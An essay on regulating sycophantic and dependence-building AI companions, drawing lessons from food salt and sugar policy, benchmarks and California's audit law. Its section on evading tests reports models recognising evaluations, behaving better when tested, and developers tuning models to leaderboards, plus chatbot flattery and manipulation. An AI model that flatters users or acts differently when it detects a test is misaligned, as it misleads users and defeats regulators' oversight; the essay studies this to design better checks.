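If the law requires companies to estimate users' ages, they no longer benefit from not knowing them. But estimation creates a privacy problem, because companies have to study users' conversations or faces, including those of adults. Legislators could limit the damage by barring companies from using age data for anything else and making them delete any documents after the check.

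The choice also depends on how serious the system's mistakes would be. If it mistakes a 17-year-old in Washington for an adult, the user sees a break reminder every three hours instead of every hour, which hardly justifies a passport check. Giving a 12-year-old access to a sexual role-play companion is a serious mistake, so adults have a weaker complaint about proving their age. For unprompted messages and prolonged goodbyes, a company could apply the protective setting to everyone and let adults change it. A child could still lie about their age to turn night-time messages back on, but would have to look for the setting.

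## Voluntary targets and industry pledges

An AI developer could switch off night-time messages without waiting for a law. Food companies have made voluntary changes for decades, and governments have often accepted their promises in place of rules. Most of these schemes achieved little, but Britain's early salt programme achieved a good deal, and legislators can look for some of the same features in an AI company's promises.

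### How Britain cut salt without a law

In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), which ministers did not control directly, set out to cut the average person's salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6. Most of that salt was already in food when people bought it, so the agency approached manufacturers. *Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015) describes how the agency set targets for 85 categories of food, published them in 2006 and gave companies until 2010 to meet them. A typical target was a cut of 10% to 20%. The agency planned to review progress after two years and then set lower targets, so that salt levels would fall too slowly for customers to notice.

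Companies could legally ignore the targets, but doing so carried risks. The agency tracked the salt in their products and tested urine from random samples of adults, which showed how much salt people ate regardless of what companies reported. Campaigners named the saltiest brands in the press, and ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies did not make cuts. Rival bakers had the same target and deadline, so none had to cut salt before its competitors.

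By 2011 average salt intake had fallen by 15%, to 8.1 grams. Salt in bread fell by a fifth over a decade. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* (Magnusson and Reeve, 2015) reports falls of 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011. Manufacturers don't deserve all the credit, because the FSA also ran a public campaign and people were adding less salt at the table. Graham MacGregor chairs the campaign group that helped design the programme, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the intake figures come from urine tests, not from his opinion.

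### When ministers loosened the scheme

In 2010 a new government moved nutrition policy from the FSA to the Department of Health. The following year the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies chose which pledges to sign. According to MacGregor and colleagues, Lansley kept the existing salt targets for 2012 only after campaigners lobbied him, and refused to set new ones for 2014. Companies could report progress in their own way, which made them harder to compare. Most of the health charities and campaign groups that had joined the Deal left. When the department finally published targets for 2017, Unilever, McDonald's and Kellogg's did not publicly commit to them.

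The Deal's calorie pledge also weakened as companies negotiated it. According to Magnusson and Reeve, its numerical measures disappeared and a commitment to report "progress" became one to report "actions". A company could then count a health education campaign as an action, even if its food had as many calories as before.

Men's salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year between 2003 and 2010, but by only 0.11 grams a year from 2011 to 2014. For women, the annual fall slowed from 0.12 grams to 0.07. If intake had kept falling at the earlier pace, England would have had an estimated 9,900 or so fewer cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018. The estimate drops to 6,100 if the decline would have levelled off anyway, and it relies on just two surveys after the change. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, suggested that progress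 had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food.

Food diaries give a more favourable picture. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* estimates that sodium intake fell by 16% between 2008–09 and 2016–17, mostly because of new recipes. But that period includes the last years of the stricter programme, and people often leave food out of their diaries. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026) cites official surveys in which salt intake rose from 8.1 grams a day in 2011 to 8.4 by 2018, and notes that companies met only half of the 2017 targets for groceries. Progress very probably slowed, and weaker oversight is a plausible reason, though nobody has shown that it was the main one.

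### A voluntary sugar target beside a levy

In 2016 the UK government announced the soft drinks levy and asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in biscuits, cereals, chocolate and other foods that children eat a lot of. According to the final results in the government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), average sugar per 100 grams in products sold in shops fell by 3.5% in the voluntary programme and by 46% in drinks within the scope of the levy. The total weight of sugar sold in the voluntary categories rose by 7.1%, partly because people ate more at home during the pandemic.

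The comparison is useful because the same government pursued both policies at the same time, and many of the same supermarkets sold both kinds of product under their own brands. The sugar programme also had most of what had made the salt programme work. It had a numerical target and a deadline, and officials published each company's progress. But it had no definite penalty for falling short, whereas a drinks company that kept its recipe knew exactly how much it would have to pay.

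But drinks are also much easier to reformulate than chocolate or biscuits. Gressier, Frost and colleagues (2025) found in *Supply- and demand-side drivers of the change in the sugar density* that shoppers moved towards less sugary drinks, which added to the effect of new recipes, while their food choices tended to offset some of the effect of new food recipes. The study can't show how much of either change the policies caused. Sugar in sweet spreads did fall by 10.1%, but largely because people bought more peanut butter.

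Milk drinks make a better comparison, because they resemble soft drinks but were exempt from the levy. The government set a voluntary target of cutting their sugar by 20% by 2021. The Treasury had said it would reconsider the exemption, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. By 2020, packaged milk drinks had 29.7% less sugar than in 2017, beating the target. Cafés and restaurants also had a sugar target, but faced no threat of a levy on milkshakes made at the counter, and the sugar in these rose by 12.7%. The café figure is cruder because it counts rarely ordered and popular milkshakes equally. Still, we would expect this pattern if the threat of a levy mattered.

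The government has since decided to end the exemption in 2028 anyway. A dairy company that did everything asked of it might wonder what it gained, although it will still owe nothing on drinks with little enough added sugar. If a government offers to hold off regulating in return for results, companies need to know which results will be enough.

### What hundreds of evaluations found

Britain's record fits a wider pattern. *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and policy processes of regulatory, voluntary and partnership policies* (Blanchard, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 483 evaluations of food policies and 14 earlier syntheses, and found that most regulations worked, while voluntary schemes and partnerships with industry had limited effects. However, 81% of the publications concerned only 12 countries, and the review covered only work in English from 2010 to 2020. Governments may also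 choose voluntary schemes for the foods that are hardest to change or the industries that are hardest to confront, in which case some of the difference in results would come from the difficulty of the problem.

There is less evidence for partnerships with food companies than their popularity suggests. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of seven partnerships in Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Results for salt content and for the calories people bought were mixed, and none of the studies measured health. Twelve studies measured effects, and the reviewers rated eight of them as low quality. The other five examined the partnerships' own documents, and all were critical.

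One American partnership shows how companies can meet a voluntary target without changing much. In 2009, sixteen large food manufacturers pledged that by 2012 they would together sell a trillion fewer calories a year than in 2007. They sold 6.4 trillion fewer. But their calorie sales were already falling before the pledge, and a recession followed their baseline year. Shu Wen Ng and Barry Popkin compared purchases with the earlier trend and found that households were buying more calories than expected from these companies and fewer than expected from companies that had made no pledge.

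Under the Responsibility Deal, too, companies pledged some things they were already doing. Cécile Knai and colleagues judged that 37% of the actions reported under six of its food pledges were clearly under way before the companies signed, and that another 37% possibly were. Of 90 organizations that signed the trans fat pledge, 91% had already removed trans fat or begun to.

New Zealand's Heart Foundation persuaded the main bread manufacturers to aim for no more than 450 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams in cheap, popular loaves. A study found that average sodium fell by 7% between 2007 and 2010, and the share of breads meeting the target rose from 49% to 90%. The study had some food industry funding and no comparison group. Even so, with one clear target and most of the market taking part, the charity seems to have succeeded where Australia's much broader programme struggled. Four years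 after it began, the Australian programme had set only 11 of a possible 124 targets.

Companies that want to improve their products often ask for rules that bind all companies. The Food Foundation's *Mandatory Reporting and Target Setting* (2026) cites a 2015 study of 161 voluntary schemes, not all of them about food, which found that many suffered because only some businesses made an effort. In the UK government's *Healthy food revolution to tackle obesity epidemic*, the head of Tesco calls for all large food businesses to be required to report how much healthy food they sell. Ministers now plan to require this and to set targets. Chaudhary, Cooper and Holmes (2026), in *Healthier Food Targets and Reporting (HFTR)*, note that the FSA may become the regulator, which would restore some of the role it lost in 2010.

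### Promises about advertising to children

In 2006 a group of large American food companies promised to advertise only healthier products to young children, or not to advertise to them at all. Dale Kunkel and colleagues (2015) found that seven years later, 80.5% of the food advertised to children on television was still in the least healthy of three categories, with no significant improvement since the promise.

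The companies mostly kept their pledges because they had written the definitions themselves. At first, each company decided which of its own products counted as healthier. Many treated a programme as aimed at children only if under-12s made up at least 35% of the audience, which left out family shows that millions of children watched. Chile's law set the threshold at 20%. Simone Galbraith-Emami and Tim Lobstein (2013) reviewed evidence from several countries and found that industry-funded reports described excellent compliance, while independent papers found that children still saw a great deal of junk food advertising. Both could be right, since the industry was checking whether companies had followed their own codes.

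Gillison, Grey and colleagues (2021), in *A rapid review of the acceptability and impact of approaches to reduce*, summarized 49 systematic reviews of measures to cut salt, fat and sugar. They concluded that limits on advertising to children are cost-effective when the law requires them but not when the industry regulates itself. Only a handful of the 49 reviews dealt with advertising, so the evidence for this conclusion is limited.

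An AI company that promises to protect "teen accounts" makes the same kind of promise. The company decides which accounts count as teen accounts, so it can keep its promise while treating thousands of teenagers as adults.

### Checking the AI companies' commitments

The food schemes suggest four questions to ask about a company's promise. Does it include a number, measured from a fair baseline? Does it set a deadline? Can someone outside the company check the result? Are there consequences if the company misses the target?

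OpenAI has published the most detail on emotional reliance. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It said that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsuitable replies in such conversations by about 80%. In difficult test conversations, 97% of the updated model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also promised to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models, and reported a score for GPT-5.1 the next month.

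Few other developers had published comparable results, but OpenAI didn't name a target score that a model must reach before release. It also wrote the standard and ran the automated marking. More than 170 mental health experts helped, but those who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% is stronger evidence that the model follows OpenAI's guidance than that the guidance is right. A model can also give good replies about attachment while users go on becoming attached, as they did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

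After withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o over sycophancy, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even where it had only rough measurements or testers' impressions to go on. This pledge addresses the mistake it made with that update, when it trusted the A/B test over its testers. OpenAI has since published sycophancy scores but no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether a launch that went ahead should have been blocked.

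OpenAI's other measures were vaguer. In August 2025 ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appeared, but it did not say how long a session had to be or what would count as success. In January 2026 it introduced an age prediction system without publishing a target for how many minors the system should identify.

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s was much easier to check. The company announced it in October 2025, set a deadline of 25 November and limited teenagers to two hours a day in the meantime. Anyone could test it by opening an account with a teenager's birth date, although that wouldn't reveal how many teenagers had claimed to be adults. Like the makers of milk drinks, the company acted when it had something to lose, as families were suing it and senators had just introduced a bill to bar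 minors from AI companions.

The table compares the commitments as they were when each began.

| Commitment | Number | Date | Outside check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK salt targets, 2006 | 85 targets | 2010 | Urine tests and product data | Ministers threaten a law |
| UK sugar programme, food | 20% cut | 2020 | Government reports on each company | Nothing definite |
| UK packaged milk drinks | 20% cut | 2021 | Government reports | Possible levy |
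| OpenAI on emotional reliance | Scores, but no pass mark | Each new model | Experts advise, but OpenAI runs the tests | OpenAI decides |
| OpenAI on sycophancy | Scores, but no pass mark | Each launch | Mostly OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI may block the launch |
| OpenAI's break reminders | None | August 2025 | None announced | Nothing announced |
| OpenAI's age prediction | No published target | January 2026 | None announced | Nothing announced |
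| Character.AI on under-18s | No open-ended chat | November 2025 | Test accounts | Lawsuits and a possible ban |

The last column leaves out one general threat. American regulators can sue a company for deceiving consumers if it breaks a public promise. Precise promises are easier to enforce this way, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep them vague. For example, it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep adjusting its reminders.

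Developers have taken steps towards a joint standard, which could supply a common test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic reported that every model it examined from either company, except OpenAI's o3, was sycophantic to some degree. It later released Petri, a free tool that lets outsiders run similar tests. The exchange showed that rivals can test each other's models, but it set no limit for either company to meet, and both have since replaced the models tested.

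Which companies sign a pledge would matter as much as the test it sets. In the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz and Talkie manipulated users most often, and a pledge signed only by the best-known developers would cover neither. It could even help those two apps if users who found the large assistants too cold switched to them.

### The case for letting companies go first

Companies can act faster than legislators. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model within days, and a statute written earlier that year would probably not have covered the problem. OpenAI also introduced break reminders two months before California's governor signed a law requiring them for minors.

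Companies also know things that regulators don't. Nobody outside OpenAI could have counted how many of its users showed signs of attachment. Similarly, food manufacturers warned during the salt talks that cured meat needs some salt to stop the bacteria that cause botulism. MacGregor and colleagues criticize the government for refusing to pay for research on how much salt is needed. A regulator that sets limits without companies' help may set them badly.

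But a company's data helps the public only if the company shares it, and the company may stop sharing it when the results are embarrassing. In Hawaii, two convenience-store chains joined a state programme to promote healthier snacks and then refused to give the evaluators their sales figures, so the evaluators had to ask customers what they had bought. A legislator who accepts a voluntary scheme should get companies to agree at the start to share their data, before anyone knows what it will show.

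In the United States, voluntary action also avoids the free-speech challenge that a law against AI assistants flattering adults would invite. But the threat of legislation made the salt programme work, and that threat is weaker here because developers may doubt that such a law would survive in court. The threat is more believable for laws that would protect children, ban assistants from claiming to be human or require developers to publish test results, so voluntary schemes on those subjects have a better chance.

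Magnusson and Reeve propose that governments start with voluntary targets and add legal requirements in steps if companies fall short. For sycophancy, a government could first ask developers to meet a common target within a year and to let an outside laboratory test their models. If too few took part, it could make testing compulsory. If the results were still poor, it could make the target compulsory too. These deadlines could be much shorter than the four years Britain allowed for its first salt targets. The government should announce all the steps at the start, while companies can still avoid the later ones by improving their products.

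## Setting thresholds and preventing evasion

Once a government makes a target compulsory, companies have a reason to study exactly what it measures. The British drinks reformulated to fall just under the levy's threshold still contained less sugar than before. But other products have met a rule without becoming much better, often because of how officials wrote the rule.

### Choosing what to measure

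A limit on sugar has to apply to a set amount of food, such as a serving or 100 grams. American labels may list 0 grams of sugar if a serving contains less than half a gram. A Tic Tac weighs 0.49 grams, so if a serving is one mint, the label could say 0 grams even though the mint is almost entirely sugar. Chile avoids this problem by measuring solid food per 100 grams and liquids per 100 millilitres. The drawback is that mustard, which people eat in small amounts, faces the same limit as breakfast cereal.

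Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, give Chile's first and final limits for solid food:

| Per 100 g | From June 2016 | From June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 350 | 275 |
| Sugar | 22.5 g | 10 g |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 4 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 400 mg |

Legislators set the limits at levels that nine in ten unprocessed foods don't exceed. They considered a separate limit for each category but decided against it, as Barahona and colleagues (2025) explain. Shoppers might have concluded that a biscuit without a label was as healthy as a yogurt without one, and officials would have had to decide which category every product belonged to.

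Britain's advertising and placement rules use an overall score instead of separate limits for each nutrient. A food gains points for calories, saturated fat, sugar and sodium, loses points for fruit, fibre and protein, and counts as less healthy if it scores four or more. A manufacturer can therefore offset some sugar by adding fibre. A similar score for AI assistants could let a developer offset flattery with good answers to maths questions, so separate limits look safer.

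### Why yogurt changed and biscuits didn't

Before Chile's law, the sugar content of juices did not cluster near the future limits. By 2018 most juices were under the first limit, many only slightly. Manufacturers also reformulated nearly all the yogurts that had been over the sugar limit, but only 5% of the biscuits that would otherwise have carried a label. Cheap sweeteners can replace the taste of sugar in yogurt, but not the bulk that sugar gives a biscuit.

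As in the cereal model, companies also considered how far a recipe was from the limit and how many customers they would lose if the product carried a label. Coca-Cola took enough sugar out of regular Fanta and Sprite to remove their labels in September 2017, but some soft drink recipes stayed the same, probably because customers who wanted to avoid a label could already buy a sugar-free version, such as Diet Coke.

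Many liquids fell below the 2016 limit and, by 2021, below the tighter one. Solid foods changed much less, and much of that change came from yogurts classed as solids in the data. Announcing stricter limits in advance therefore helped where recipes were easy to change, but helped less with products that are hard to reformulate, such as biscuits.

Rebolledo and colleagues applied the final limits to best-selling products from every year of their study. The share of products over at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in 2020. Among liquids, it fell from 51.9% to 26.1%. The share of breakfast cereals over the sugar limit fell by 40 percentage points, while the share for sweets hardly changed. The study has no comparison country, so it can't show how much of this the law caused. The share of solid foods over the calorie limit stayed at about 46%. A company that replaces sugar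 with starch can lose the sugar label without cutting calories.

### How low should the limit be?

The best limit depends on whether a regulator expects recipes to change. For example, five cereals might contain 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and each maker might be willing to remove up to 8 grams to avoid a label. With a limit of 25, only the 30-gram cereal changes, and it loses 5 grams. With a limit of 16, the 18-gram cereal loses 2 grams and the 24-gram cereal loses 8, so the total reduction is twice as large. But a limit of 8 is too strict, because only the 12-gram cereal can meet it and the other four carry labels without changing.

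In their 2023 model of the Chilean cereal market, Barahona and colleagues compared two planners. One ignored changes in recipes and set the limit where labels would tell shoppers the most. The other foresaw that companies would change their recipes and so set a lower limit, which reduced sugar intake by a further 38% and increased the benefit to consumers by 20%. These figures apply to cereal and depend on the model's assumption that new recipes taste the same.

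A limit on flattery chosen only to inform users might divide today's assistants roughly in half. A regulator who expected developers to retrain their models could set a lower limit that most of them could meet with some effort. To find that limit, the regulator would need evidence about what retraining costs and how it affects the assistant's other behaviour. Without it, the regulator might choose a limit that no developer can meet.

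### Sweeteners and exempt drinks

Sweeteners were the easiest way to meet a sugar limit. Luick and colleagues found that, among drinks at Tesco within the scope of the British levy, the share containing a sweetener rose from 73% before the levy took effect to 80% afterwards. An earlier study led by Natalia Rebolledo found that the share of preschool children in Chile consuming sweeteners rose from 78% to 92% after the labelling law.

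Whether this defeats the purpose depends on how sweeteners affect people. In a 2012 Dutch trial, Janne de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 children either a sugary or a sugar-free drink every day for 18 months. The children given the sugar-free drink gained about a kilogram less. But in 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners to control weight, citing a lack of long-term benefit and possible risks, though it made the advice conditional because the evidence was uncertain. Replacing sugar with sweetener is probably an improvement for a child who drinks a lot of cola, but it won't teach the child to like water. Mexico's labelling law addresses this substitution by requiring products with sweeteners to carry an extra notice that they are not recommended for children.

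Exemptions leave a larger gap. Of the 87 drinks in the levy's top tier that Luick and colleagues could follow, 52 moved to a lower tier or out of the levy. Of 175 exempt drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, only three fell below that level. Many exempt drinks were pure fruit juices, whose makers can't replace the sugar with sweetener and still call the drink pure juice. Government figures show that packaged milk drinks improved under their voluntary target, so an exemption doesn't always stop progress. But it removes the levy's incentive, and legislators need a better reason to exempt a product than its wholesome reputation. A tutoring app that praises every answer could gain an exemption because of a similar reputation.

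### The argument over ultra-processed food

A rule can also define a product by how companies make it. The best-known example is NOVA, a food classification developed by the Brazilian nutrition researcher Carlos Monteiro and colleagues. Zokaityte explains in *EU Food Law and Ultra-Processed Food Markets* (2025) that NOVA's "ultra-processed" group consists of industrial formulations, typically with five or more ingredients, that contain additives home cooks rarely use. The classification doesn't depend on the amount of sugar, salt or fat, so Diet Coke is ultra-processed even though it has no sugar or fat.

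Supporters say that the definition of ultra-processed food captures harms that nutrient limits miss. In Hall's ward trial, people ate more on the ultra-processed diet even though the researchers had matched the two diets' nutrients. Zokaityte also argues that food companies exaggerate doubts about the definition to shift attention from their products to consumers' habits.

The definition is nonetheless hard to apply. Véronique Braesco and colleagues (2022) gave French food and nutrition specialists the ingredients of 120 products and asked them to sort the products into NOVA's four groups. All the specialists agreed on only three. Unclear categories matter more in a law than in a study of thousands of people's diets, because a company could lose a contract if an inspector put its bread in the wrong group.

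In October 2025, California became the first American state to define ultra-processed food in law. The definition, in a law on school food called AB 1264, combines processing with nutrients. A product counts as ultra-processed if it contains an additive with one of several listed functions, such as thickening or colouring, and has either a sweetener or a high level of saturated fat, sodium or added sugar. Legislators left the hardest decision to the state's health department, which must determine which of these foods are "of concern". Schools have until 2035 to stop selling those foods.

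The three approaches disagree even about simple products:

| Packaged product | Chile's warning labels | NOVA | California's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet cola | None | Ultra-processed | Ultra-processed |
| Shortbread made only from flour, butter, sugar and salt | Sugar, saturated fat and calories | Usually not ultra-processed | Not ultra-processed |
| Unsweetened apple purée with a thickener | None | Ultra-processed | Not ultra-processed |

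A law covering assistants "trained on user ratings or return visits" would have the same problem. It would cover a frank assistant whose developer used ratings to fix its grammar, but miss one that had learned to flatter from its training text. Outsiders would also find a model's training harder to check than an ingredients list. How a developer trains a model is a good clue about where to look for harm, but the limit should apply to what the assistant does.

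### Which assistants count as companions

American legislators have tried several definitions of "companion chatbot". Gluck and Fryc, who were tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states during 2026, warn that similar systems may face different duties in different places.

California and Washington define companion chatbots by capability. California's 2025 law covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The law's exclusions include customer service bots, video game characters with limited dialogue and voice assistants that don't sustain relationships, according to National Law Review.

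New York's 2025 law covers AI systems based on the relationship they actually simulate. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), a system must simulate a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* groups Oregon's law with New York's.

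Other proposals define their scope by a product's purpose. The Senate bill to bar minors from AI companions would cover chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or therapy.

The table shows how each definition might apply to one general-purpose assistant as its developer adds features. No court has settled these questions, so the answers are only likely ones.

| The assistant | Capability (California) | Ongoing relationship (New York, 2025) | Purpose (Senate bill) |
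|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions and forgets each conversation | Doubtful | No | No |
| Remembers users and chats warmly | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Also asks, unprompted, how a user's divorce is going | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Adds a "best friend" mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer could escape New York's definition by removing unprompted questions from its product, which might be a real improvement. If courts relied on what a company said about its product, the company might escape a purpose test just by changing its marketing. Capability is harder to disguise, but a capability test covers many assistants that nobody uses for companionship. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warns that a shop's chatbot could fall under Washington's law if the shop designed it to build brand loyalty.

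The broad definition seems better if its duties are light until a test finds a problem. A shop's chatbot could then pass a short test and carry on, while a company whose general assistant behaved like a clingy partner couldn't avoid the rules by calling it a productivity tool. If companies had to check users' ages and pay for an audit for every covered product, the narrow definition would be easier to defend.

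### What the benchmarks score

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or conversations with a method for scoring the replies. Several groups published benchmarks for sycophancy in 2025, but the benchmarks measure different things.

SycEval, by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, tests whether a model changes its answer to a maths or medical question when the user disputes it. The three models tested did so in 58% of cases. In 44% of cases the model changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and in only 15% it changed from a right answer to a wrong one. A regulator who used the 58% figure would penalize assistants for accepting corrections. SYCON-Bench, by Jiseung Hong and colleagues, applies pressure over several turns and measures how soon a model gives in and how often it changes its position.

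ELEPHANT, from several of the researchers behind the flattery experiments, scores whether a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct criticism, accepts a doubtful assumption or excuses bad behaviour. One of its tests gives the model each side of the same quarrel in a separate conversation. In 48% of cases, models told both people they were in the right. This test is especially useful for a regulator because nobody has to decide who was right. If the two people can't both be right, at least one of those answers must be flattery.

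Tests for dependence-building behaviour are cruder. INTIMA, by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite, sends a model 368 messages like those people write to AI companions and classifies each reply as encouraging companionship, keeping a boundary or neither. All four models in the first test encouraged companionship more often than they kept boundaries. DarkBench, by Esben Kran and colleagues, includes messages that test whether a model tries to form a friendship with the user. Both score single replies, and nobody has shown that a better score on either means fewer dependent users.

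The benchmarks don't agree on which models are worst. Of the three models in SycEval, GPT-4o gave way least often and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often. In ELEPHANT's first results, GPT-4o was among the most flattering models and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least flattering. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the gap in SycEval was only six percentage points and the two benchmarks tested different Gemini models. Still, a company that could choose its own benchmark would have a good chance of finding one it did well on.

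We should expect some disagreement because sycophancy takes more than one form. Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activations and found that false agreement and excessive praise corresponded to different patterns. They could reduce one while barely affecting the other. A law against sycophancy therefore needs at least two measurements, since a model can stop calling an essay brilliant and still agree with a wrong date.

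### Ways to pass without improving

A developer whose companion fails a test for praise could cut the praise and make up for the lost appeal with memory or unprompted messages. If the companion gave half as many compliments but began sending three affectionate messages a day, its score would improve while users received 21 more messages a week.

Chile's experience shows why a rule should cover several features. Barahona and colleagues found little evidence that companies improved one regulated nutrient while worsening another that was still under its limit, but the use of sweeteners, which had no limit, increased. Regulators should therefore expect companies to substitute ingredients or features the rule doesn't cover.

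Memory can also change how often a model agrees with a user. Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without that background. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a summary of information about the user increased its agreement by 45%. Testers therefore need accounts with weeks of realistic history.

Developers can also train for the published test. In April 2025, Meta entered a special chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous replies, and it ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. A published test can also lose its value by accident, because test questions end up in the text that developers collect for training.

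Researchers can estimate how much this matters by writing a new version of an old test. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 school maths problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models' scores hardly dropped. A regulator could likewise write a private set of test quarrels to match the public ones, and treat a large gap between the two scores as a reason to investigate.

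Unlike a biscuit, which has the same amount of sugar in a laboratory as in a kitchen, a model may behave better when it detects a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The experiment measured how well models recognize tests when asked, so it doesn't show that they behave differently when they suspect one. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of such suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

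An assistant's score could be badly distorted if it can detect when it is being tested. Suppose an assistant wrongly sides with users in 30% of ordinary disputes but never does so when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of the test conversations, its score will be 6%. Making the test longer won't help, because the extra conversations will contain the same clues.

### Hidden tests and real conversations

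Food inspectors buy packets from ordinary shops so that companies can't prepare a special batch for them. Testers of AI assistants should likewise use the public app through ordinary accounts, not a version the developer supplies. The regulator could publish its method and some sample conversations so companies know what the rule requires, but keep the other test conversations secret and replace them regularly. A company that failed would need to see enough of the evidence to contest the result, and the regulator would then have to stop using the conversations it had disclosed.

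Keeping test questions hidden makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but the model may still detect that a conversation is artificial. Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose software detected laboratory tests and reduced diesel emissions during them. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit.

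The equivalent for an assistant is to measure real conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described taking ChatGPT conversations, removing details that identified the user, and having a new model write the next reply. The models' outputs mentioned testing much less often than in conventional tests. A company can do this before a launch, which would have been useful with the GPT-4o update. But the real user never answers the new reply, so this method can't show how the conversation would have continued.

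Companies can also study conversations after they happen. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used software to look for replies that could distort users' beliefs or take decisions away from them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. On a service handling 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 severe cases daily. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships, and users rated the riskier conversations more highly.

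Real conversations contain secrets, and a law requiring companies to send them to the government would be worse than many of the harms it was meant to prevent. An auditor could instead run the regulator's software on the company's computers and take away only the totals. The company would still control which conversations the software analyzed, so the auditor would need to check how the company chose them.

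### California's audits

California has gone furthest in putting outside checks into law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT.

The text in CalMatters (2026) uses the capability definition from California's 2025 law. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cite the public benchmarks the company consulted. If the company relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. This discourages companies from simply reporting a good score on a familiar test, though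 a weak explanation might satisfy the law.

The law also covers several features at once, which makes substitution harder. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from giving children praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off by default, though some memory is allowed for 16- and 17-year-olds. Sessions are limited to an hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The law replaces California's earlier rules for known minors, including the three-hour break reminder. A company that doesn't want to determine users' ages can apply the protections to everyone, but it may change the default settings only for people it knows are adults.

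Independent audits start later, and a company with an existing chatbot has until January 2029 to complete its first one. It must then repeat the audit every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a major change if it concludes in its own assessment that the change would increase the risk to children. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, payment can't depend on the result, and the lead auditor signs under penalty of perjury. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

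Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Chile similarly gave small food producers three extra years, because fixed costs are harder for small businesses to bear. But unlike a small biscuit maker, which sells few biscuits, a small companion company can have millions of users. An exemption based on the number of child users would fit the risk better than one based on revenue.

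The attorney general can get the audit report only by requesting it with good cause, and the report stays confidential. The public gets a high-level summary. Fines are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

The law's main weakness is that it sets no numerical limit. The auditor describes the company's policies, the tests behind its safeguards and any departures from the law, but doesn't have to report how often the chatbot flatters a child. Two companies could pass with very different rates, and parents couldn't compare them. Leaving out a limit may be sensible for now, given how little the benchmarks agree. California could still require auditors to run the same hidden set of conversations on every chatbot and publish the rates. Legislators could then use those rates to judge what a realistic limit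 might be before writing one into law.

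## Lobbying, lawsuits and pre-emption

For decades, food companies have tried to stop limits from becoming law and asked courts to strike down those that passed. AI companies have started to do the same. In the United States, they have a stronger free-speech argument than most food makers, because their product consists largely of words.

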